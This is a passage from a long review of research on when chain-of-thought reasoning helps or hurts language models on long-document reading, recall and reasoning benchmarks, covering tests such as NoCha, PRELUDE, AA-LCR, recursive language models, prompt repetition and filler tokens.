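The numbers are somewhat uncertain. The novels are old and in the public domain, so models may have seen them in training, although Gupta and colleagues found that models could rarely answer the questions without the text. The results also depend on one model to write the questions and another, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers.

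### When reasoning models lose to a model that answers directly

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, released AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions, in August 2025. Each question requires facts from several company reports, legal documents or other professional texts that total about 100,000 tokens. A typical task is to compare financial figures across reports, so a model has to find the right numbers and calculate with them.

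The three best models were all reasoning models, led by o3 at 69%. But GPT-4.1, which answers without a thinking stage, beat the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini. GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens, while the test's documents came close to the other two models' limit of 128,000. A model that reads long inputs badly may gain little from reasoning about them. Since the models differ in many other ways, the result can't show whether R1 would have done better or worse without its reasoning.

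Over the whole test, o3 wrote 2.7 million tokens, about 120 times as many as Amazon's Nova Premier, which wrote 22,000. People also found the questions difficult and typically answered 40–60% correctly on the first attempt. They largely agreed with the official answers once they saw them.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A right answer doesn't prove that the model understood the text. For seven of the NoCha books, three of the researchers read the explanations behind correct verdicts. They found errors in 17% of the explanations from Claude 3 Opus, 22% of those from GPT-4o and 66% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about whom a character had called to dispose of a body. It quoted a real line that disproves the claim, but it also cited a choking that never happens in the book. The verdict earned full credit, but the choking would count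 as an unfaithful statement in a summary.

Yu and colleagues looked for this problem in a harder task. Their test, PRELUDE, has 795 short prequels, each an invented episode from a character's life before the book begins. The model must decide whether each one is consistent with the book. In one prequel, Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* studies an Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators judged this inconsistent, partly because the novel never shows him with such expertise. They accepted another prequel, in which he deciphers an alchemist's manuscript as a boy, because it suits a learned man. For 88% of the prequels, the evidence is in more than one part of the book.

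On 100 of the prequels, people checked both the answers and the reasoning:

| Reader | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with excerpts | 66.0% | 47% |
| OpenAI's DeepResearch, with web search | 63% | 51% |

Gemini trails people by 13 points on correct answers but by 36 on sound reasoning. The first gap is small mainly because the question has only two possible answers. A model that reasoned soundly about 43% of the prequels and guessed at random on the rest would get 71.5% right on average, slightly more than Gemini did. Lucky guesses alone can therefore explain why Gemini often reached the right answer with bad reasoning. Guessing presumably inflates scores on other tests with few options too, and NoCha's paired scoring removes only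 part of this effect.

The models without excerpts had only their memory of the books, so their results are little evidence of how well they read. On all 795 prequels, excerpts totalling about 20,000 tokens raised GPT-4o's average F1 score from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7 and R1's from 61.3 to 59.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't necessarily carry over to long texts, and suggest that stronger models rely more on memory and neglect what they read. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, improved from 53.5 to 60.0 with the excerpts.

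A tendency to reject too much explains R1's results better than neglect. With excerpts, its F1 score rose from 53.4 to 66.9 for inconsistent prequels but fell from 69.2 to 51.3 for consistent ones. Yu and colleagues describe models focusing on minor or debatable inconsistencies. GPT-4o showed a similar tendency on NoCha when given only five excerpts from the book. It judged 90% of the false claims correctly but only 34% of the true ones. A model that is given only a fraction of a book can easily mistake missing support for a contradiction.

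A model's written reasoning can also be too literal, even when the model has the whole book. One true NoCha claim describes the ghost of the heroine's grandmother as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned carefully about the wording but rejected the claim because the novel never explicitly calls the ghost benevolent. A reader would infer this from how the ghost comforts and protects the heroine throughout.

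Checking the evidence a model relies on would expose some of these cases. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a version of NoLiMa with texts of up to a million characters. The model must name the character and cite the needle, so a lucky guess at the name isn't mistaken for a correct reading.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In August 2025, the best model scored 69% on the original professional-documents test. In November 2026, the best score on a revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, was 88.7%, by Kimi K3. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the revised version includes texts as short as 10,000 tokens. Still, short-answer questions about 100,000 tokens of documents no longer separate the best models well.

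Tests that require a complete answer remain hard. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models combine information from long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if it is complete and none of its claims contradicts the record. The highest score in each category belongs to a different model, each at its maximum effort setting:

| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction of the record | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
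| Complete | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Both | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

The best models can almost entirely avoid contradicting a medical record, but they omit something required in at least a third of cases. This resembles the difference between faithfulness and coverage in summaries, and coverage is much harder here. These models all ran at maximum effort, so a lack of thinking time is unlikely to explain the omissions.

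In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar result for GDP.pdf, a test in which models draw on 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages in total. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. A model passes a task only if its answer meets all of an expert's criteria, so the score understates how good a typical answer is. A model with a 91% chance of meeting each of twelve criteria would pass about 32% of the time. An answer that missed one criterion would still be useful for many purposes, but a reader would have to find out which one it missed.

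These leaderboards show how much models have improved, but not how much of the improvement is due to reasoning, because the newer models also have better training and longer input limits. The Qwen3 comparison is older but is still better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

### A model that calls itself on parts of the text

The people who judged the prequels tended to form a hypothesis, return to the book for evidence, and then revise it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model work in a comparable way. They don't put the long text into the model's prompt. The procedure has four steps:

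1. The software stores the text in a programming environment and tells the model only its length, its opening and how to access it.
2. The model writes code that inspects the text or splits it into parts.
3. The code can send any part to a model with its own instructions, as often as necessary, and store the answers.
4. The model sees a shortened version of the results and writes more code, until it has a final answer.

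Zhang and colleagues compared this method with giving GPT-5 the whole text and letting it reason at medium effort. One test, OOLONG, contains a long list of questions that the model must sort by type and count, so the answer depends on nearly every line. In a variant, OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition. The OOLONG texts have 131,000 tokens and the OOLONG-Pairs texts have 32,000, so both fit within GPT-5's limit. In the recursive versions, GPT-5 writes the code and the cheaper GPT-5 mini handles the parts. Scores are out of 100, and costs are averages per task.

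| Method | OOLONG | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole text in the prompt | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Code only, no further calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Calls on parts of the text | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Calls that can make further calls, two levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| The same, three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

A single chain of thought failed almost completely on the pairs test. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, so a model that wrote ten tokens about each would write about 5 million tokens. With code, the model needs to classify only the 1,000 entries, and the program can form the pairs. Most of the improvement on this test came from the code, since the version without further model calls scored 43.9. On OOLONG, code alone did worse than GPT-5 with the whole text, and the score rose only when the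 program could also call a model on parts of the text. This is because classifying a question by meaning requires a model, and without those calls the program had to rely on keywords.

The 12-point gain on OOLONG is uncertain because it amounts to only about six of the test's 50 tasks. The gain on the pairs is far too large to be chance, even with 20 tasks. The recursive version consistently beat GPT-5 alone on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens, across these tests and a simpler needle test.

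Adding levels of calls doesn't always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 36.0 on OOLONG when given the whole text and 48.0 with one level of calls, but 26.0 with two levels and 32.0 with three. It often made programming errors, and each added level gave it more chances to make them.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the task is divided, as results on *LongCoT* show. This reasoning test has short inputs, but its problems have many steps that depend on each other. On a smaller version of the test, letting GPT-5.2 call itself raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32.0% and its overall score to 65.6%.

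Understanding a novel may be hard to divide in this way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how each call works in its own context and returns only its answer to the call above. A call that reads chapter three therefore misses that chapter twenty exposes the narrator as a liar, unless the call above detects this and has chapter three read again. The guided question lists for characters had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested recursive models on harder and more natural long texts. Sorting and counting entries shows that a model can process every line of a text, but understanding a novel also requires working out which lines change the meaning of others.

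## Where written reasoning helps and where it does not, across kinds of task

Written reasoning may not help equally with every reading task, whether that is counting entries in a list, finding one sentence or judging how a friendship changed. Experiments on a wider range of tasks make it easier to see where written reasoning helps, partly because most of those tasks have one right answer.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with experiments that ran the same model on the same questions with and without a chain of thought, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, which a program could solve, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, including reading comprehension, commonsense and text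 generation, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. These are the average scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Harder reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
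| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The fourth row includes the reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The published scores on those questions alone average 73.5 for direct answers and 73.2 with a chain of thought. Six models improved with a chain of thought and eight got worse. GPT-4o gained almost 7 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost almost 4.

On knowledge questions, written reasoning helped mostly with arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues examined MMLU, a dataset of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, as a rough sign of calculation. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain, and reasoning made almost no difference on the rest.

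One of the datasets is closer to summarising, because it asks for free-form answers. The researchers had the models plan each answer before writing it, and showed only the answer to an LLM judge. The share of answers that the judge scored 4 or 5 out of 5 rose only slightly.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of solving a problem benefits from written reasoning. In one of their mathematics problems, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to write that 1.2 times the true number is 48, and carrying it out means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

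The researchers had models write plans for solving problems as short programs, or as formal statements for logic problems. The model then answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing, or software executed the plan. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and software usually did the steps better than the model. The researchers call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

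This may be why planning does so little for summaries. Once a writer has decided which points matter and how they connect, little is left to carry out in this sense. The difficult part is the plan itself, and no software can check whether it's good.

The study is limited to prompted models from before reasoning models became common, and it deliberately left out models trained to write a chain of thought. Most of its own datasets are multiple choice, and the passages are short. Later results on long documents are much more favourable to written reasoning. On *LongBench v2*, a non-reasoning Qwen3 model gained about as much from an instruction to reason first as other Qwen3 models did from built-in reasoning, so training isn't the whole reason for the difference. Harder questions and longer texts probably matter too.

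Later work also suggests that a small average gain can hide larger gains and losses. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, extended thinking helped when the right answer depended on what a speaker meant socially rather than literally. It hurt on questions with a trick in the wording and on everyday physics, where the model sometimes began with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting the reasoning reduced the problem. Models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one. They did better when they reasoned first and then matched their conclusion to the options.

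### Easy questions

Reasoning can't add much if a model already answers well without it. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* by running eight Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, on questions that a bright middle-school pupil could answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the models, without thinking and then with it. The reading questions come from SQuAD 2.0. For half of them, the passage contains no answer, and the model has to notice this.

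| Task | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, short passages | 73.1 → 75.7 | 73.1 → 71.0 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 97.7 → 97.4 | 99.7 → 97.7 |
| Recalling obscure facts | 5.5 → 7.3 | 12.8 → 15.0 |
| Easy logic puzzles | 93.8 → 99.6 | 96.3 → 100 |
| School word problems | 74.3 → 93.5 | 74.8 → 91.5 |
| Dates, hardest level | 0.9 → 85.7 | 8.7 → 45.4 |

On reading comprehension, thinking helped five of the eight models and hurt three, including the two largest. The average gain was just over 1 point. The largest model wrote about 290 words per question with thinking on and 28 with it off, and scored 2 points lower with it on. That difference is only nine questions out of 420, so it could be chance, but thinking clearly gave no large benefit.

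The date questions are the opposite case. An easier question is what date falls 10 years and 21 days after 26 February 1068. At the next level, the same interval is given as 3,674 days. The answer is still 19 March 1078, but the model now has to count through years of different lengths. Without thinking, the largest model's accuracy fell from 95.5% at the easier level to 32.2% at the next. At the hardest level, which triples the number of days, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from almost zero to 86%.

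Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is useful only in a narrow middle range, because the largest model stayed at around 50% on the harder dates even with thinking. They attribute this to a limit on what the model can represent. But four smaller Qwen3 models scored between 80% and 86% on the hardest level, so the ceiling seems specific to the largest model. The models also wrote more than 300 words per answer on these dates with thinking "off", so the comparison is between some written steps and many more. The comparison is cleaner on the reading questions, where most answers without thinking were under 30 words.

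### Recalled facts

When a model has to answer from memory, more thinking can make it hallucinate more. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without documents or search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they didn't know. The researchers counted wrong answers as hallucinations, but not responses of "I don't know".

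For most models in the study, thinking longer didn't reliably raise the share of right answers. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost the same accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was an exception at first. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by more than 6 points when its budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because it often couldn't finish its reasoning within the smaller budget. Doubling the budget again added nothing. Switching thinking on can still help, but the benefit of thinking longer levels off.

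Wrong answers often became more common when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, their share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. Two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a small model trained on R1's reasoning, gave fewer wrong answers.

Both changes come mainly from how often a model attempts an answer. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined the question in 93% of cases and answered correctly in 7%.

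Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra attempts to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b has to recall when an AI association honoured a researcher. At low effort it considers a few possibilities and declines to answer. At high effort it writes "maybe in 2005", mentions a CV and a list of fellows, neither of which it can consult, and ends up "fairly sure it's 2005", which is wrong. The explanation is plausible because a guess that the model has written down becomes part of the input for every later token.

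The numerical evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The researchers describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer would appear about three times as far in when counted in tokens. The amount of text after the guess clearly grew, and the model repeated the guess more often in that text. That fits confirmation bias, but it would also happen if the model had settled on the answer and then kept writing.

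Thinking can't help much here for a more basic reason, which is that an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, doesn't follow from anything else. A model that only processes its own output can't gain information about such a fact that it didn't already have. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this as an upper limit on accuracy. The limit matters less for reading, because the source is in the prompt. But a similar process could affect a summary if the model speculates about something the source leaves open and later treats the speculation as established.

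### Right answers that models abandon

Even when a model reaches the right answer, it may not keep it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens:

1. The model writes its full chain of thought and a final answer.
2. The researchers cut the chain of thought after each line, including before the first.
3. At each cut, they add a sentence that makes the model answer immediately.
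4. They record the first cut at which the answer is right, and whether the final answer is right too.

If the model keeps the right answer to the end, the extra text was only a waste. If the final answer is wrong, the researchers call it harmful overthinking. Most of their tests involve images, but they also tested two models on text alone. These are the results for Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition:

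| Measure | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Right after full reasoning | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Right at some point | 77.9% | 91.7% |
| Right at some point, wrong at the end | 22.1% | 33.3% |

Reasoning helped a lot on both tests, but in half of the final errors on GPQA, the model had given the right answer when its reasoning was cut off earlier. In a food-web example, a model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

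Some of these lost answers were probably just guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. Qwen3's reasoning averaged about 125 lines, which gave the researchers many chances to record the right option while the model was switching between options. Guessing can't explain the result on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999. However, all four AIME percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so that sample may have been very small. In the tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the reverse of what guessing would produce.

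Nobody can use the third row of the table as a stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. A practical alternative is to stop once the model's answer has stayed the same for five lines. In the tests with images, this halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3% and raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse because errors build up over the chain. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no errors are corrected, a 20-step chain has an 82% chance of being error-free, while a 200-step chain has only a 13% chance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to errors accumulating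 at each step and found that the best length gets shorter as models improve. A 2025 result on how much reasoning is too much may therefore not hold for a newer model.

### Irrelevant details

Many texts contain details irrelevant to the question. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to test whether longer reasoning gives these details more influence over the answer. In the simplest task, the prompt says you have an apple and an orange, adds some probability statements or lines of computer code, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two.

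Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. With larger thinking budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was probability statements and to about 80% when it was code. In their chains of thought, models take up the irrelevant numbers, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier with the probability statements and improved with more reasoning when the distraction was code.

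o3 had trouble with a different version, in which the question resembles a famous puzzle. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding more distracting sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox was then harder to recognise.

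A third task used real data on students, and models had to predict their grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding example students and their grades to the prompt mostly corrected this. A summariser must also decide which details matter, so it too may do better with examples, as the plain request did in Yuan and Zhang's experiment.

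In some runs, the researchers set the reasoning budget. In others, they let the model reason freely, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The largest fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions, comes from the ranked answers. Longer reasoning may not have caused that fall, because a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. With set budgets, R1's accuracy on that task stayed about the same. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy fell in both kinds of run.

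The tasks are also artificial, and Gema and colleagues designed them to provoke failures. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added, longer reasoning did no harm.

### Tasks where deliberation also harms people

Psychologists have long known that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave six of these tasks to language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They expected reasoning to hurt the models only on tasks where people's difficulty comes from language itself, rather than from something specific to people, such as a limited working memory.

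In the first task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then judges whether a new string follows the same rules. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set, o1-preview scored 57.7%, not far above chance, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. That gap is between two different models, so it isn't purely an effect of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't get worse when it reasoned, but it did poorly either way.

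In the second task, the model has to recognise a face among others that fit the same verbal description. Reasoning lowered the scores of all six models tested, though for one the drop could easily be due to chance.

The third task is the most relevant to reading. A model has to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour that identifies it. After one pass through the list, all the right answers are in the prompt. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when it answered directly. It needed 12.5 when it reasoned first, because it kept looking for a general rule and gave too little weight to the answers it had already seen. A model that reasons before summarising a text could similarly settle on a general account and overlook an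 exception, though nobody has tested this.

Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising contradictory statements from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, and it made no significant difference to a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments with 80 features each, because they could add up the features in writing. People do badly at this task because they can't remember all the features. The early version of the paper describes a clean split between the two groups of tasks. In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues call the effects in the second group mixed, which fits the numbers better. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 5 points on the contradictions.

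### A rule, and a result that fits it badly

Most of these results fit the rule that reasoning helps when an answer can be broken into steps whose results can be written down and checked. Counting 11,022 days through the calendar fits because each year's total is a number the model can use and check in later steps. Reasoning does not help with the letter strings because what makes a string look right is hard to put into words. It does not help with recalled facts because the model can write down a guess but has nothing to check it against.

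The rule also covers some reading tasks. Sprague and colleagues' datasets include murder mysteries in which the solver has to establish who had motive, means and opportunity. The solver can confirm each of these separately in the text, and reasoning moderately improved the results. Checking a summary sentence against its source has the same structure, but deciding what a summary should leave out does not, because no intermediate result shows whether the decision was right.

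To test the rule properly, someone would have to classify the tasks before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could too easily explain away a task without a gain by saying it couldn't be broken into steps. Readers could write questions about the same set of novels, and annotators could list the steps each question requires and rate how easily another reader could verify those steps. If the rule is right, thinking will help most on the questions whose steps are rated easiest to verify, even among questions that the model answers correctly equally often without thinking.

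Results on MuSiQue, another of Sprague and colleagues' datasets, fit badly with the idea that written reasoning helps when a question breaks into steps that can be checked. MuSiQue questions combine facts from several passages, much like asking for the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin, and each step can be checked against the passages. Yet the 14 models averaged 63.5% when they answered directly and 62.4% when they reasoned first. Without Qwen 2 72B, which lost almost 13 points, the averages are 63.1% and 62.8%.

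The logic puzzles in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* seem to fit the rule even less well, but they are weaker evidence against it than they appear. An eight-by-eight grid takes 64 deductions, each of which the model can write down and check, yet when models reasoned without a set budget, their longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than their shorter ones. However, a model also writes more when it gets stuck. With set budgets, several models did better with more thinking, and most of the others showed no clear trend. The rule also doesn't claim that more steps always help once the necessary ones are done.

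The MuSiQue result is harder to reconcile with the rule. The most likely reason reasoning doesn't help there is that the steps are too easy. If a model can look up both the scientist's country and its capital in a single pass, writing down the first result adds nothing. The rule would then need a second condition, that the steps together are too much for the model to do at once. This condition can also be tested by asking a model each step as a separate question. When the model answers every separate question correctly but fails the combined one, reasoning should help, and if it still doesn't, the rule is wrong.

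The models may also fail because they never find one of the passages, as often happened in *NOVELHOPQA*. Written steps let a model check what it has found, but it can't check a scene it overlooked, because that scene doesn't appear in its reasoning.

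## Extra computation without written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, it computes more and produces text it can draw on. Most experiments so far change both, so they can't show whether a gain came from the words or from the computation. Researchers have tried to separate the two by giving a model its input twice, adding meaningless tokens before the answer, and running the same layers several times.

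### Reading the input twice

A model reads from left to right, so in the sentence "The case was so heavy that the jury needed nine days to reach a verdict," it can't tell that the case is a trial rather than a suitcase until it reaches "jury". If the prompt contains the sentence twice, every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first, so the model can encode the second "case" as a trial.

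A second copy of the text adds computation but no serial steps, because the model processes both copies in the same pass. For the 10,000-token document in the earlier example, the second copy takes another 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, twice as many as 5,000 tokens of thinking.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on 14 datasets. Their prompt gives the question, adds "Read the question again:" and repeats it. These are some of the results for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, as percentages of right answers:

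| Task | Direct answer | Read twice | Chain of thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 24.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.8 | 52.4 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| Working out dates | 40.9 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 52.6 |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Hard science questions (ARC Challenge) | 72.0 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 76.0 |

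On the word problems, reading the question twice gained 5 points, while written reasoning gained almost 40. The coin task shows the same pattern even more clearly. When an answer depends on many steps, a second reading can't replace working through them. On the commonsense and science questions, however, a second reading helped more than written reasoning did, which suggests that the model's difficulty there had more to do with understanding the question.

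The results for ChatGPT were less consistent. Rereading raised its accuracy on all seven arithmetic datasets when the prompt asked for reasoning, but lowered it on four of them when the prompt did not. The drops may have occurred because ChatGPT already wrote out steps on such problems and the unusual prompt disrupted this.

Part of the benefit may also come from the instruction to reread. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 1.7 points from the full prompt but only 0.3 when the question appeared twice without the words "Read the question again". Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then fell. Xu and colleagues suspect that many copies of the question lead a model to repeat it instead of answering it.

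In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt without adding any instruction. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks, some of them in two formats. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

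The pattern of gains fits the word-order explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, so that the model first processed them without the question as context. The largest published gain is on a task with the same ordering, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. The second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can count the names with the question already in context.

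The researchers designed that task and one other to show the method at its best, and up to 14 of the 47 wins come from those two tasks. The other benchmarks are exam-style questions and mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence about reading a long document.

Most of the advantage of repeating the prompt disappeared when the models also reasoned step by step. Repetition then improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often start by restating the user's request. Part of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from a second reading, which a repeated prompt can provide more efficiently because the model processes it in parallel.

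### Longer texts and summaries

*LongBench v2* and the other long-document tests used a single copy of the text, and there is much less evidence on repeating it. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. If the passage comes first, repeating the question afterward can't change how the model encoded the passage.

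*PARTREP* (2026) tested repeating the full prompt on RULER, the set of artificial long-text tasks on which thinking lowered Qwen3's scores. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points at one text length and 2.3 at another, but did not rise at a third. In the paper's main tests, on Qwen2.5-3B, full repetition raised average accuracy by about 1.6 points but lowered it on two sets of exam questions. Repeating only selected parts of the prompt raised average accuracy almost as much and avoided those losses. Selective repetition would matter for a novel, because two full copies may not fit within a model's input limit.

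The experiment closest to summarisation is a small pilot by Jaaouine and King (2025), *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*. Six models summarised eight abstracts of papers on yeast. Some prompts repeated one or two sentences from the abstract after the full text of the abstract. The researchers chose these sentences either at random or for their similarity to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion". Both kinds of repetition significantly increased the number of words the summaries shared with the abstracts.

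Jaaouine and King use this overlap as a proxy for fewer hallucinations, but they did not check the summaries' claims against the abstracts. Copying also increases overlap, and seeing a sentence twice may simply make the model copy more. If so, repetition would push the model towards the copy-delete strategy that Brown and Day found in younger pupils. The summaries might well be more faithful, but not because the model understood the abstracts better.

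### Dots in place of reasoning

Having a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning tests whether extra computation alone is enough. Each dot gives every layer another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. But unlike a written word, a dot can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Dots therefore let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't add layers between the question and the answer.

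Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this on a puzzle that suits parallel computation. The input is a list of two-digit codes, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and the task is to determine whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in each digit position. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. Each dot's position can process one pair of codes, and a later layer can check for a third code that completes the triple.

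The researchers trained a small four-layer model on a version with three digits per code. With 12 codes in the list, it scored 66% when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% with dots. With six codes, it could learn the task with or without dots.

Their other puzzle is more like reading a document and then getting a question about it, because the model has to count pairs of codes that cancel out but gets the key for decoding them only at the end of the list. In the best of five runs for each method, accuracy was 78.7% for immediate answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. The filler repeated the input with dots interspersed, so the gain may have come partly from rereading. Still, the model got about nine tenths of the benefit of written steps without writing down any intermediate results.

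The models learned to use the dots only with a particular mix of training examples. Half contained dots, and the other half contained written steps that could all be done in parallel. When every example contained dots, a model did no better than one that answered immediately. When the written steps built on each other, models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Dots also have a theoretical limit, since they don't help a transformer with long enough versions of the swapped-hats puzzle.

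Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Newer models can use it without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer and measured the effect on two large open models:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
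| Recall two facts and add | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and find a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
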